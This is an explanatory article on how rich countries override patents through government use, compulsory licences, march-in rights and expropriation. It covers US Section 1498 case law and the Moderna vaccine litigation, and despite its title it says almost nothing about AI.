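# Government Use and Compulsory Licensing of Patents in Rich Countries, and What They Imply for AI

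## What a patent is and how a state can override one

A patent is a time-limited right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. States grant patents so that inventors can profit from their work, and in exchange inventors publish how their inventions work. Rich countries also keep legal powers to override patents. A government may use an invention, or let someone else use it, without the owner's consent, though the owner is normally paid. Governments have used these powers for inventions including warships, aspirin and an HIV drug. Whether the powers could also apply to an AI system depends largely on what patents cover.

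### What the owner gets

According to the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), a patent lets its owner exclude others from making or selling an invention but does not entitle the owner to make or sell it. The owner may be barred from selling a product if someone else still holds an earlier patent on one of its components, or if another law bans the product. A US patent applies only in the United States and generally lasts 20 years from the filing date if the owner pays the maintenance fees.

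The 20-year term is also an international minimum under TRIPS, the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights, which binds members of the World Trade Organization. Article 29 of TRIPS requires an applicant to describe the invention clearly and completely enough for a person skilled in the field to carry it out. States may also require the applicant to disclose the best method the inventor knew of at the time. The description dates from the application, so it leaves out whatever the company later learns about running the process reliably or cheaply. This is know-how, the practical knowledge needed to make an invention work, much of it unwritten. A patent also doesn't include physical materials, such as cell cultures, samples or specialised machinery.

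Some of what the patent leaves out may be protected as a trade secret. Under Article 39 of TRIPS, a trade secret is information that people in the relevant trade do not generally know or have ready access to, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The law stops others from getting it by dishonest means such as breach of confidence. One product can easily have both kinds of protection, with the basic invention disclosed in a published patent and the production details kept secret.

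Overriding a patent does not give the licensee the owner's know-how or trade secrets. The European Union made this explicit in its newest law on the subject, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645* (2025), which lets the European Commission license patents across the whole Union in a crisis. According to its preamble, nothing in the regulation should be read as requiring owners to disclose them. ECTA (2026), a European association of intellectual property practitioners, pointed out that some patents are hard or impossible to use without the know-how. It asked whether a licensee could obtain the know-how through a clause that forbids owners and licensees to undermine the licensing process. The preamble suggests not, because it excludes a duty to disclose under any part of the regulation. The preamble also acknowledges that regulators may be barred for some years from relying on the original company's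 test data to approve a copy of a medicine, so a firm with a valid licence could still be unable to sell the medicine.

### Refusing a rival, or only charging one

Lawyers distinguish two ways of protecting a right such as a patent. Under a property rule, anyone who wants to use the invention needs the owner's agreement, and a court will enforce a refusal with an injunction, an order to stop. Under a liability rule, others can use the invention without the owner's agreement if they pay an amount set by someone else, usually a court. Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed drew this distinction in 1972. *Public Patent Powers*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, uses it to explain that when a government overrides a patent, an official moves the patent from a property rule to a liability rule.

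Replacing the owner's right to refuse with a right to payment changes the bargaining even if no court ever rules. Suppose an invention would earn a rival $10 million a year. An owner who can refuse may hold out for nearly all of that, or refuse to license it at any price. Once the owner can only claim payment, the rival has little reason to offer more than a court would probably award.

American courts sometimes also let a company keep using a competitor's or other owner's patent in return for a royalty. Until 2006 they granted injunctions almost routinely to patent owners who won their cases. In *eBay v. MercExchange* the Supreme Court then required the owner to show an irreparable injury that money would not adequately compensate, a balance of hardships in the owner's favour, and no harm to the public interest. Courts now refuse injunctions more often to owners who don't make anything.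 *Merck Sharp and Dohme Limited v Shionogi and Co Limited*, a case summary from the United Nations trade and development body UNCTAD, describes how US appeal judges disagreed in 2007 over whether to call a continuing royalty ordered by a court a compulsory licence. The majority held that it is not one, because only the one defendant benefits. Judge Rader thought it was one whatever the court called it.

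Defenders of injunctions argue that patents are hard to value, so courts will tend to award too little, and that investors need to know they can keep competitors out. *Public Patent Powers* also reports the counterargument that a large enough payment rewards invention too. Much of the dispute is therefore about the size of the payment.

### One invented filter, four ways to override its patent

Suppose a company, Larkfield, holds patents in the United States and Germany on a filter that removes lead from tap water. A rival, Brook, could make the filter at half the price, but Larkfield refuses to license the patents. Normally, Brook would either stay out of the market or face an injunction.

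**Government use** means that the state, or a contractor acting for it, uses an invention without the patent owner's consent but pays the owner. Suppose the US Army orders the filters from Brook for its bases. Under Section 1498 of the U.S. Code (*Patent and copyright cases*), Larkfield can claim money from the United States but cannot stop Brook from filling the order. Brook still may not sell the filter to households on its own account. Germany has an equivalent in Section 13 of its Patent Act. A patent has no effect there where the federal government orders use of the invention for public welfare, according to *Legislative Implementation of Flexibilities*, a collection of national provisions kept by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. Kluwer Patent Blog's *German government plans possibilities to limit patents in view of corona pandemic* (2020) adds that the German state owes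 the owner equitable remuneration.

**A compulsory licence** is permission that a state grants to use a patented invention without the owner's consent, normally against payment. Brook applies for the licence itself, and if it succeeds, it can sell to anyone and pays Larkfield a royalty. It would have to apply in Germany, because the United States has no general compulsory licensing law, only special ones for federally funded inventions, atomic energy and clean-air technology. Some writers call every override a compulsory licence, including government use, which causes confusion. All EU member states have compulsory licensing laws. The new Union-wide licence adds to these, and the European Parliament's *Compulsory licensing of patents in crisis situations* (2025) lists its four conditions: a declared crisis, a need for the invention to secure supplies, no other adequate means within a reasonable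 time, and a chance for the owner to comment. The Union-wide licence does not cover defence products.

**March-in rights** apply only if public money paid for the invention. Suppose university researchers invented the filter with a grant from the Department of Energy, and the university gave Larkfield an exclusive licence. The Bayh-Dole Act, a US law of 1980, lets recipients of federal research money keep the resulting patents, but the government retains some rights. Under the U.S. Code section *March-in rights*, the department that funded the work can require Larkfield to license Brook on reasonable terms, and can grant the licence itself if Larkfield refuses. The department must first find that one of four statutory conditions holds, for instance that Larkfield is not reasonably satisfying a health need. Brook could then sell to the public. The Army would owe nothing for its own filters,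 because the Act gives the government a royalty-free licence from the start.

**Expropriation** goes furthest, since the state takes the patent itself. Larkfield loses the right to exclude anyone, and the government can license the filter, sell the patent, or keep Larkfield out of its own former market. In the United States, government acquisition of private property is a taking, and the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation. Courts hearing Section 1498 claims, which concern mere use, also asked whether the government had "taken" a patent before working out the payment, according to the Congressional Research Service (1989).

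Governments have mostly acquired patents outright during wars and their aftermath. *Public Patent Powers* recounts that in the First World War a US official, the property custodian, acquired tens of thousands of enemy-owned patents and applications and auctioned Bayer's aspirin patent to an American company. In the Second World War the custodian seized at least 40,000 and offered Americans royalty-free licences on them. In 1946 Congress revoked all patents useful solely for producing fissionable material and compensated their owners. The US government does not appear to have bought out a patent since.

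None of the four would tell Brook how Larkfield stops the filter's coating from flaking, if Larkfield worked that out after it filed.

### What the treaty allows

TRIPS came out of the trade negotiations that created the WTO in the 1990s. It lets each state choose its grounds for granting a compulsory licence, a right that WTO members reaffirmed in a declaration at Doha in 2001. Article 31 sets the rules a state must follow, both for government use and for licences to private firms.

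The authority must consider each case on its individual merits, which makes a blanket licence over a whole class of patents hard to justify. The would-be user must first have tried, for a reasonable time, to get a licence on reasonable commercial terms. A state may waive that step in a national emergency, in other cases of extreme urgency, or for "public non-commercial use". The last waiver matters most for government use because it requires no emergency, so an agency can start using an invention and deal with the owner afterwards. The agency need not search for patents beforehand, but it must promptly inform the owner if it knows, or has demonstrable grounds to know, that it is using a valid patent.

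Under Article 31, the owner must receive "adequate remuneration" that takes account of the economic value of the authorization, but the article sets no rate. A court or a separate higher authority must be able to review both the decision and the payment. The authorization must be non-exclusive, so the owner can go on selling, and it must stay within the purpose for which the state gave it. It should also be possible to end the authorization once the circumstances that led to it have ended and are unlikely to return.

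Products made under an override must go predominantly to the domestic market. Article 31*bis*, added later, relaxes that limit for medicines exported to eligible countries. If a court or agency has found anti-competitive conduct, the state may drop the prior-negotiation and domestic-supply rules and take the misconduct into account when setting the payment. A state may override patents on semiconductor technology only for public non-commercial use or to correct anti-competitive conduct.

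Under Article 44.2, a state that has respected the conditions on government use may limit the patent owner's remedy to the remuneration and withhold injunctions, including against private firms that the government has authorized. Section 1498 is a law of this type.

Treaty conditions like these affect national law. Canada had to end its system of drug licences because the draft treaty envisaged a much more restrictive one, according to *Patent Protection for Pharmaceutical Products Under the World Trade Organization Agreements* (Smith, 1997), a research paper for the Canadian Parliament.

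### How many such powers the United States has

Public argument in the United States concentrates on Section 1498 and march-in rights, but the statute book holds many more powers. For *Public Patent Powers* the author searched the U.S. Code, as it stood on October 28, 2022, for the word "patent" and read each law that came up. The count was 113 express powers in 68 laws, of four types:

- 40 powers for the government to obtain a licence for itself
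- 40 for the government to obtain the patent
- 26 to license third parties
- 7 to regulate directly how owners use their rights

The total counts twenty-two laws twice, once in each of the first two groups, because they authorize an agency to acquire both licences and the patents themselves. The search also missed laws that use only the term "intellectual property", and it left out laws that could affect patents without mentioning them. The article's example of the latter is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private production for national defence, because an order to manufacture something could amount to an order to infringe a patent.

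American officials readily override patents to meet the government's own needs but hardly ever to let one company compete with another. Agencies and their contractors regularly use inventions without a licence and leave the owners to claim payment. Secrecy orders, which hold back a patent for national security, are also common, with 6,057 in force at the end of the 2022 fiscal year. The International Trade Commission can decline to block infringing imports on public-interest grounds, but it had done so only three times. Agencies appear never to have ordered a compulsory licence for a private competitor under the clean-air law or the Bayh-Dole Act. The record for atomic energy is unclear, though congressional testimony suggests there may have been two cases.

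Canada and Germany have both done the latter. The table compares their licensing systems with the two American powers. It shows Canada's system as it stood from 1969 to 1993.

| | Section 1498 (US) | March-in rights (US) | Canada's drug licences | Section 24 of the Patent Act (Germany) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | The agency that uses the invention or authorizes a contractor; a court later settles the claim for payment | The agency that funded the research | The Commissioner of Patents | The Federal Patent Court |
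| **Which patents** | Any US patent | Patents on federally funded inventions | Patents on medicines | Any patent in force in Germany |
| **What triggers it** | Use by or for the government | One of four statutory conditions | An application, unless there is good reason to refuse it | Failed attempts to get a licence, and a public interest that demands one |
| **Who may then use the invention** | The government and its contractors, for government purposes | The applicant the agency accepts | The applicant, including for imports | The applicant |
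| **Who pays the owner** | Normally the government | The new licensee | The licensee | The licensee |

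## How Section 1498 lets the US government use any patent

Section 1498(a) lets a federal agency use any US patent without permission from a court, the patent office or the owner. Yet Congress wrote the first version in 1910 to help patent owners, who until then often had no way to make the government pay for using their inventions.

### How owners gained one defendant and lost another

Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the United States unless Congress has agreed. In the nineteenth century Congress allowed suits over contracts but not over wrongs such as patent infringement. *Schillinger v. United States* (1894) concerned a patented concrete pavement that a contractor had laid in the Capitol grounds. The patent's owners sought payment in the Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the government. The Supreme Court held that the Court of Claims had no power to hear the case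 because the owners were alleging a wrong and had no contract to sue on. A patent owner could win only by showing that the government had agreed, at least by implication, to pay.

The 1910 Act removed that obstacle by letting patent owners claim reasonable compensation in the Court of Claims if the United States used their inventions without a licence. Two years later, in *Crozier v. Krupp*, the Supreme Court relied on the Act to block a suit for an injunction. The German arms maker Krupp had sued General William Crozier, the US Army's chief of ordnance, to stop him from making guns that it said infringed its patents. The Court treated the Act as an exercise of eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use if it pays for it. Crozier's infringement therefore became a lawful taking, and Krupp could claim compensation from the government.

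The Act did not mention private companies that built things for the government. In *Cramp v. Curtis Turbine* (1918), a shipyard making torpedo boat destroyers for the Navy argued that it had the same protection as the Navy. The Supreme Court disagreed, finding "no ground for the proposition" that a government contract carried a right to infringe, according to a court brief by the National Association of Manufacturers (2026). The ruling let patent owners sue Navy suppliers while the country was at war. Contractors were liable even when they followed detailed government specifications, according to the law firm Renner Otto's *The Immunity of Government Contractors for Patent Infringement*.

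Within months, Congress amended the 1910 Act, which had given patent owners the right to sue the government. From July 1, 1918, the law covered inventions "used or manufactured by or for the United States", and owners could sue only the government for this use, not its suppliers. The Supreme Court said in 1928 that the purpose was to relieve the contractor "entirely from liability of every kind" for infringement in making things for the government.

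In 1942, another wartime law added the sentence that courts argue over today. Under that sentence, use by a contractor, a subcontractor or "any person, firm, or corporation" counts as use for the United States if it is "for the Government and with the authorization or consent of the Government". The Army's chief lawyer explained at the time that the change was meant to remove any doubt about subcontractors and other suppliers.

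### What happens when an agency uses an invention

When the Army orders Brook's copies of the Larkfield filter, nobody applies for a licence. The statute does not require the Army to declare an emergency, find that Larkfield charges too much, or negotiate with Larkfield first. Unlike TRIPS, it also does not require the Army to notify Larkfield.

Morten and Duan (2020), in *Who's Afraid of Section 1498?*, argue that the statute is well suited to a crisis because the government can start using an invention at once, choose how widely and for how long to use it, and leave an impartial court to set the payment afterward. They think commentators who call the power a "nuclear option" have its history wrong, since the government has used it routinely and Congress has repeatedly widened it.

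The government must authorize or consent to the use of a patent, usually through a standard clause in the purchase contract. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, has two versions of this clause. The basic version covers, among other things, inventions embodied in the articles that the government accepts under the contract. The broader version, Alternate I, covers "all use and manufacture" of any US-patented invention in performing the contract, including by subcontractors at any tier. Neither version requires anyone to identify a patent, so a contracting officer who includes the clause may be authorizing the infringement of dozens of patents that neither the government nor the contractor has heard of.

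The government can also limit its consent or withhold it. In its *Statement of Interest* in the Moderna litigation, the U.S. government accepted liability only for one vaccine contract signed in August 2020. In a second contract, from 2022, it expressly withheld consent, according to NTD's *US Says Government, Not Moderna, Should Face COVID-19 Vaccine Lawsuit*.

Consent can also be implied. The U.S. government (2023) told the court in the same case that consent is "implied by necessity" where the government's own action causes the infringement. For example, in *IRIS v. Japan Airlines* (2014), IRIS had a patent relating to electronic identity documents and accused the airline of infringing it by processing passengers' passports. Federal law required the airline to examine those passports, and it could not comply without taking the allegedly infringing steps. The Federal Circuit, the appeal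 court for patent cases, held that IRIS had to sue the government instead, even though the airline had no government contract to do the work.

If Larkfield sues Brook anyway, Brook can raise Section 1498 as a defence, but it must prove that its use was for the government and that the government authorized it. Once both are established, the patent owner can do little, as the Federal Circuit's decision in *Arlton v. AeroVironment* on February 4, 2026 shows. The Arlton brothers held a patent on a drone with two counter-rotating rotors and had developed the technology under small-business research contracts with the military. The government gave the follow-on work to AeroVironment, which helped to build NASA's Mars helicopter. Patently-O's *Patent Suit Over NASA's Mars Helicopter Blocked by Government Contractor Immunity* (2026) reports that the brothers sued AeroVironment and lost. The defence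 also covered a copy of the helicopter that stayed on Earth.

An owner in that position has to sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims, which now does the old Court of Claims' work and sits without a jury. The government can still argue that the patent is invalid or that the product does not infringe it. An owner who wins receives "reasonable and entire compensation", usually a royalty, but cannot get an injunction or the triple damages that an ordinary court can award. The statute also lets independent inventors, nonprofit organizations and companies with no more than 500 employees recover reasonable legal costs, unless the court finds that the government's position was substantially justified. If the case has been pending for more than ten years, they can recover those costs even if the government's position was justified.

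The government does not always bear the final cost, because an indemnity clause in the contract may require the contractor to reimburse it. During the Second World War, the Army and Navy used these clauses to bargain for patent licenses. According to the National Association of Manufacturers, about 165 manufacturers licensed their own patents to the government for one dollar each in return for a waiver of the indemnity.

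An owner who is unsure which court to use may not be able to sue in both, because a separate law, Section 1500, stops the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a claim if the owner already has a suit over the same matter in another court. mNG Bio has sued both Moderna, in Massachusetts, and the United States over the COVID-19 vaccine. In April 2026, the government asked the court to dismiss the claim against it, partly on this ground, according to an opinion of the U.S. Court of Federal Claims (2026). The government also objected that mNG had reserved the right to argue that Moderna was the one responsible.

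### Foreign processes and claims for a taking

The statute excludes claims "arising in a foreign country". This exclusion is easy to apply to a machine built and used abroad, which a US patent does not cover anyway. It is harder to apply to a patented process, because a supplier can carry out the process in another country and ship the result to the United States.

The manufacturer Zoltek had patented a process for making carbon-fibre sheets. Zoltek said material made this way had gone into the F-22 fighter, which Lockheed Martin built for the Air Force. Some of the processing had taken place in Japan. In 2006 the Federal Circuit held that Zoltek had no claim against the government, because a process is used in the United States only if every step takes place there. The trial judge then let Zoltek pursue Lockheed instead, which was the kind of suit Congress had tried to end in 1918.

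The Federal Circuit changed its position in 2012. Under ordinary patent law, importing or using a product made abroad by a process patented in the United States is infringement. The court held that Section 1498 covers this kind of infringement too, so Zoltek could sue the government but not Lockheed. A patent owner can therefore still seek payment when a contractor uses the patented process overseas and brings the product back.

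Zoltek had also argued that the government's use was a taking under the Fifth Amendment. The Federal Circuit rejected the argument in 2006, relying on *Schillinger*, but set that ruling aside in 2012 and left the question open. It returned to the question in *Golden v. United States* (2020). Larry Golden, who held patents on devices for detecting chemical, biological and other hazards, claimed that the government had taken his property by using his inventions. The court held that a patent owner who accuses the government of infringement must sue under Section 1498 and cannot bring the same complaint as a taking.

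This is in tension with *Crozier*, which treated the statute as a form of eminent domain. The *Brief of 16 Former Judges, Former Officials, and Academic Scholars* (2025), filed in the Moderna litigation, calls Section 1498(a) an eminent domain statute. *Golden* is compatible with that description, but it means that an owner cannot use the Constitution to get around the statute's exceptions, such as the one for inventions that federal employees made as part of their official work.

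### Could the government use it for everyone's medicines?

Soldiers who drink from Brook's filters are easy to count as the government. It is much less clear whether Section 1498 would cover a cheap copy of a patented drug that goes to a Medicare patient, or to someone who pays at a pharmacy. (Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for older people.)

Brennan, Kapczynski and colleagues argued in *A Prescription for Excessive Drug Pricing* (2016) that the statute can be used for such drugs. They would reserve it for prices that cause "sizeable deadweight loss" (quoted in Morten and Duan), meaning that many patients go without a drug although they would pay more than it costs to make. Adam Mossoff, Sean O'Connor and Evan Moore replied in a 2018 article that Section 1498 does not let the government authorize infringement just so that a company can sell more cheaply on the market.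 Mossoff and O'Connor have also argued, with Braden Kresh, that the statute covers only the government's own procurement.

The statute's wording does not settle the matter. It never mentions procurement, and "any person, firm, or corporation" is very broad. But the use must be both for the government and with its consent, so consent alone cannot be enough. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for United States as Amicus Curiae* (2026), filed in support of Moderna, cites the main cases on whether a use is for the government.

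| Case | Who used the invention, and how | "For the Government"? |
|---|---|---|
| *Hughes Aircraft* (1976) | A maker of satellites that Britain would own, under a joint defence programme | Yes |
| *Larson* (1992) | Health providers who treated patients with splints and casts, with federal programmes reimbursing the cost | No |
| *Sevenson* (2007) | A company cleaning up hazardous waste under an Army Corps of Engineers contract | Yes |
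| *Advanced Software* (2009) | Regional Federal Reserve Banks and their supplier, detecting forged Treasury checks | Yes |
| *IRIS* (2014) | An airline processing passports as federal law required | Yes |

These cases make it hard to argue that Section 1498 covers only procurement. The Treasury was not a party to the contract in *Advanced Software*, and the government bought nothing in *IRIS*. According to the Federal Circuit, the use must benefit the government more than incidentally, but others may benefit too.

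The broad reading is hard to reconcile with *Larson* and with an offshore oil dispute that the Federal Circuit discussed in *Sevenson*. The oil company had leased drilling rights from the government and needed official approval for how it installed its platform. Its drilling was still not for the government, because the government had not sought or required it. A generic drug company that sells to private patients with only federal permission looks a lot like that oil company.

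Medicare falls somewhere between these cases. The Federal Circuit has explained *Larson* by noting that the government paid for the splints but neither required their use nor controlled the providers. If Medicare simply reimburses pharmacies for whatever doctors prescribe, *Larson* is a serious obstacle. It would be a much weaker one if a federal agency ordered the generic drug itself and supplied it to Medicare patients. So the case law favours Brennan and colleagues where the government orders the drug, and their opponents where it only gives a company permission to sell. The Moderna litigation should decide whether an order is enough when the drug then goes to the public.

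### The suits over Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine

In August 2020 the Army agreed to buy Moderna's vaccine as part of Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines. The contract included the broad consent clause. Moderna sold just over 500 million doses under the contract for about $8.2 billion. About six million doses went to federal employees, and nearly all the rest went to the public.

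Arbutus and Genevant, which hold patents on the fatty particles that carry the vaccine's genetic material into cells, sued Moderna in Delaware in February 2022. They wanted a royalty and did not try to stop sales, according to Fierce Pharma's *Moderna fronts $950M to settle yearslong COVID patent litigation with Genevant, Arbutus*. Moderna replied that they should be suing the government. Judge Mitchell Goldberg declined to dismiss the case at that early stage. The government then confirmed in writing that it had consented and accepted responsibility, but the case stayed in Delaware.

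On February 2, 2026, another judge, Joshua Wolson, ruled on Moderna's defence. His *Order* (2026) upheld it for vaccines that went directly to government employees and rejected it for all the others. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum* gives his reasons. Wolson accepted that the government had consented to any necessary infringement. But dictionaries from the period when Congress wrote the law defined "for" as introducing the intended recipient, and he concluded that the government itself had to be that recipient. He also argued that if a benefit to the public were enough, the second requirement would be redundant, since officials presumably see a public benefit in whatever they authorize. He found the case indistinguishable from *Larson*. He treated doses for employees differently because they kept the government running, much as phones and staples do.

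Wolson added that Section 1498 does not cover indirect infringement, which means causing or helping someone else to infringe. On that view, the owners could pursue Moderna for indirect infringement even for the employees' doses.

The Justice Department attacked the ruling in its brief to the Federal Circuit. A patented method can be used for the government without producing anything that has a recipient, so the dictionary definition fits only half of the statute. Oddly, Section 1498 would plainly have applied if the government had made the vaccine in its own factory and given it to the public, but under Wolson's reading it does not apply when the government pays a company to do the same. Agencies that stockpile medicines often cannot know who will receive them when they buy them. The department warned that patent owners could obtain injunctions against contractors in the middle of a federal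 programme, and that suppliers would raise their prices to cover the risk.

The department has the stronger argument on precedent. Wolson's opinion does not discuss *Advanced Software* or *IRIS*, and a rule that the government must be the recipient is hard to reconcile with *Hughes Aircraft*, where Britain was to own the satellites. *Larson* is also a weak match because the government had ordered nothing in that case. Wolson's concern about the second requirement is stronger, because the department says a purchase contract with a consent clause is enough by itself. The American Intellectual Property Law Association argued in its brief (AIPLA 2026) that courts, not the executive branch, must decide whether a use in federal procurement is for the government.

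The answer could affect much more than vaccines. If the department is right, an agency with the money and the legal authority to buy a drug could probably have generic copies made for the general public. The National Association of Manufacturers supports Moderna but doesn't want that result. It opposes compulsory licensing in general, and it asked the court to confine the case to a company that had made a life-saving product in a public health crisis. In *Amicus Brief in Arbutus v. Moderna*, Mossoff sided with the patent owners, arguing that Section 1498 does not apply to doses that private companies distribute to private citizens. On Wolson's reading, even the drugs that the Department of Veterans Affairs gives its patients might fall outside the statute, since most veterans are not federal employees.

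Moderna and the two owners settled in March 2026, days before a jury trial was due to begin, but left the Section 1498 dispute for the appeal court to decide. Moderna agreed to pay $950 million in July 2026 and accepted a judgment that it had infringed four valid patents, according to IPWatchdog's *Moderna Settles with Genevant and Arbutus, Ending LNP Patent Dispute* (2026). It will owe up to $1.3 billion more if the court holds that the statute does not protect it. The full $1.3 billion would be about $2.60 for each of the 494 million disputed doses, compared with the roughly $16.40 a dose that the government paid. According to Indian Pharma Post's *Moderna strikes $950 million global settlement with Arbutus & Genevant*, the extra payment would be due within 90 days, and the owners would refund it with interest if Moderna won in later proceedings.

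In case Moderna wins its appeal, the owners also sued the United States in the Court of Federal Claims on March 19, 2026. If Moderna does win, they can seek payment there, and taxpayers could end up paying for the disputed doses. The government has not conceded that the vaccine infringes, however, and may raise defences of its own.

Moderna filed its appeal on March 24. The Federal Circuit heard argument in the autumn, and one judge repeatedly asked why the vaccine work was not "for the government", according to Law360's *In Moderna Row, Fed. Circ. Mulls What's 'For The Government'*. Judges' questions at a hearing don't reliably predict the ruling, and no ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

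The same question is open in a second Delaware case. Northwestern University sued Moderna in October 2024 over three patents on similar particles, and in November 2025 a judge refused to dismiss most of its claims. In May, Northwestern University (2026) asked the court to throw out Moderna's Section 1498 defence, arguing that Moderna had already lost on this issue against Arbutus and could not reargue it, and that Wolson had read the statute correctly. A win for Moderna at the Federal Circuit would undercut both arguments. Moderna has failed with a different defence, based on the government's licence to Northwestern's patents, according to Law360's *Northwestern's IP License With Feds Doesn't Protect Moderna*.

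## Government use in practice, from warships to medicines

In the argument over medicines for the public, one side says the US government has routinely overridden patents for a century, and the other says it has done so only to supply itself. These claims are hard to check because agencies file nothing when they rely on Section 1498. Most known cases came to light because a patent owner sued or an industry complained.

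### Aircraft and steel in the two world wars

Even before the 1910 Act, the head of the Navy's ordnance bureau complained that the Navy's torpedo supplier, the E.W. Bliss Company, had used patents to make the government "accept the terms offered or get no torpedoes", as Morten and Duan recount.

Aircraft were a bigger problem. In 1913 the United States had six military planes and France had 266. The usual explanation is that the Wright brothers' patent suits had frightened off American manufacturers, though some historians dispute it. In March 1917, a month before the country entered the First World War, Congress set aside $1 million to acquire aviation patents by purchase or by "condemnation", meaning compulsory purchase. The Wright and Curtiss companies then agreed to pool their patents for a royalty of $200 a plane, compared with the $1,000 the Wright company alone had been charging. The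 War and Navy Departments thought even $200 was too much for the number of planes they expected to order, and they threatened to condemn the patents. In March 1918 the companies accepted $100 a plane, up to a total of $2 million.

The government got that price without taking any patents, but it had threatened to take them outright, which goes well beyond what Section 1498 allows.

During the Second World War, an Army witness told a House committee in March 1941 that the War Department had no present need for a law limiting patent injunctions, but by October 1942 the department could list patent problems with aeroplane parts, recoil springs, radio and steel milling. The problem with steel was supply, because the mills that did not infringe were already at full capacity. For the other items the problem was mostly royalties. Companies had agreed royalty rates in peacetime that led to enormous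 payments on wartime orders, and a court had ruled in 1925 that the government-use statute did not apply where the government already had a licence.

Congress dealt with this in the Royalty Adjustment Act, the same 1942 law that extended Section 1498 to subcontractors. A department could replace a royalty it considered excessive with a lower one, and the owner could sue for the difference. The power was to lapse six months after the war. A Navy witness said that most owners had already "patriotically" accepted much lower royalties, but some had insisted on the full rate. Even the American Patent Law Association approved of regulating royalties during the war.

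### How the lowest bidder came to win

In peacetime, officials were more careful with patent owners. Humphrey (1974), in *A History and Analysis of Section 1498 of Title 28*, found only nine Comptroller General decisions on patent infringement between 1922 and 1957. The Comptroller General heads the federal audit office and ruled on how agencies could award contracts. A 1933 decision let agencies require bidders to show that they had the right to use a patent if the work was certain to need it.

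That changed in 1958 because of an Air Force plan to buy 12,450 rubber tubes for connecting oxygen masks to regulators. The Herbert Cooper Company made the lowest bid, but the owners of a patent on the tubes had refused it a licence. The Air Force concluded that the patent was valid and that Cooper would infringe it. A licensed company had bid less than 3 percent more, a difference about equal to the royalty, and the Air Force asked whether it could buy from that company instead.

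The Comptroller General's office said the Air Force could not turn down the lowest bid to protect a patent owner, because doing so would improperly restrict competition and Section 1498 already gave the owner a claim for payment. Cooper had also agreed to reimburse the government for any award, so the Air Force stood to save a little money while Cooper bore the risk. The Air Force protested that indiscriminate use of the statute would be "inimical to and destructive of" the policy behind patent law, but the Comptroller General repeated the ruling in October. The correspondence is in *Patent Infringement* (1965), the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record of hearings on a bill that would have overturned the ruling.

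### Tetracycline from Italy

The ruling mattered much more for medicines, where the gap between bids could be very large. Italy had granted no patents on drugs since 1939, so Italian companies could legally copy American drugs there. In a case the Comptroller General decided in 1960, the military's medical supply agency had received an Italian offer for tetracycline, a widely used antibiotic, that was 72 percent below the lowest American bid. On a later contract for about 100,000 units of another drug, the patent owner's side quoted $2.30 a unit, and the agency paid a foreign supplier $1.30.

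Austin Smith, president of the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the military had spent about $10.1 million on unlicensed foreign drugs between December 1959 and August 1964. The Veterans' Administration had bought some too. Nobody at the hearings gave a figure for the total saving. If those two contracts were typical, the military's drugs would have cost between $18 million and $36 million from licensed suppliers. The contracts may not be typical, though, and this estimate ignores shipping, import duties and inspections.

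The hearings also contain no figure for the compensation the drug companies received. Thomas Beddow, a lawyer appearing with Smith, said that the Court of Claims normally awarded a percentage of what the government had paid the infringer. Under that method, the patent owner receives a smaller royalty when the government buys a cheaper copy. Smith said an owner would probably wait two to four years for a decision, and longer if there was an appeal.

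The industry had other complaints. Some of the Italian suppliers had received drug cultures and process information stolen from American Cyanamid, and three people had pleaded guilty in New York. The agencies had indicated that they no longer bought from those companies. Smith argued that Italian copiers paid nothing for research, and that the government was overlooking the jobs and taxes lost by buying abroad. Senator John McClellan, who chaired the hearings, thought the sums were small but was troubled that one part of the government issued patents while another bought from infringers.

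The bill, from Senator Harrison Williams of New Jersey, would have allowed unlicensed use only where the Secretary of Defense found that national security required it. The Commerce Department objected that the owner of a patent on weather modification could then dictate when the government might save lives and crops. The Defense Department, NASA and the Aerospace Industries Association, whose members sold to the government, also opposed the bill. House members had introduced sixteen similar bills, but Congress passed none.

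The Pentagon was unenthusiastic about overriding patents, however. John Malloy, its deputy assistant secretary for procurement, testified that the Pentagon did not routinely encourage unlicensed use but had to accept bids without regard to patents. He called deliberate infringement in response to exorbitant prices "rare", and said that Congress could amend the purchasing laws to let officials deal only with patent owners in suitable cases.

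The National Small Business Association pointed out that an inventor who sold to the government could be better off keeping a design secret than patenting it. This was because the Comptroller General had recently stopped agencies from awarding contracts to low bidders when the government had used another company's unpatented, confidential designs without permission.

### The same drug in British hospitals

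In 1961 Britain's health minister, Enoch Powell, also bought tetracycline from companies that imported it without a licence, but for National Health Service hospitals. He relied on Section 46 of the Patents Act 1949, which let a government department use a patented invention "for the services of the Crown", or authorize a supplier to do so. British law calls this form of government use Crown use. The department and the patent owner would agree terms, and a court would set them if they could not.

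Pfizer, which held the British patent, sued. It argued that "the services of the Crown" meant the government's own activities, such as the armed forces, and that a drug given to a hospital patient served the patient rather than the Crown. In *Pfizer v. Ministry of Health* (1965) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the argument by three votes to two. Lord Reid reasoned that an invention is used for the services of the Crown when members of those services use it in the course of their duties. He saw no good reason to treat uses that benefit particular individuals differently from uses that benefit the whole community.

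Lord Reid's approach depended on who was doing the work, which is almost the opposite of Judge Wolson's approach in the Moderna case, where the question was who received the vaccine. The British decision does not bind American courts, and the British statute has different wording. The decision also depended on the state running the hospitals, so the closest American equivalent would be a veterans' hospital rather than a pharmacy that Medicare reimburses. In 1968 Parliament extended Crown use further, to medicines supplied through the health service's family doctors and pharmacists.

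### Navigation systems, practice targets and bullets

American agencies kept using patented equipment without licences after the 1960s, mostly with little notice outside the courts. In the 1970s the British company Decca won a ruling that the United States had used its patent in Omega, a radio navigation system for ships and aircraft, even though one of the transmitters was in Norway. In *TVI Energy v. Blane* (1986), a company bidding for an Army contract had demonstrated heat-emitting practice targets. The Federal Circuit held that Section 1498 covered the demonstration, so the patent owner could not sue the bidder.

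Some patent owners who sued the government got nothing. Liberty Ammunition claimed that the Army's lead-free rifle rounds infringed its patent, and in 2014 the Court of Federal Claims awarded it about $15.6 million. The Federal Circuit found no infringement and reversed the decision two years later.

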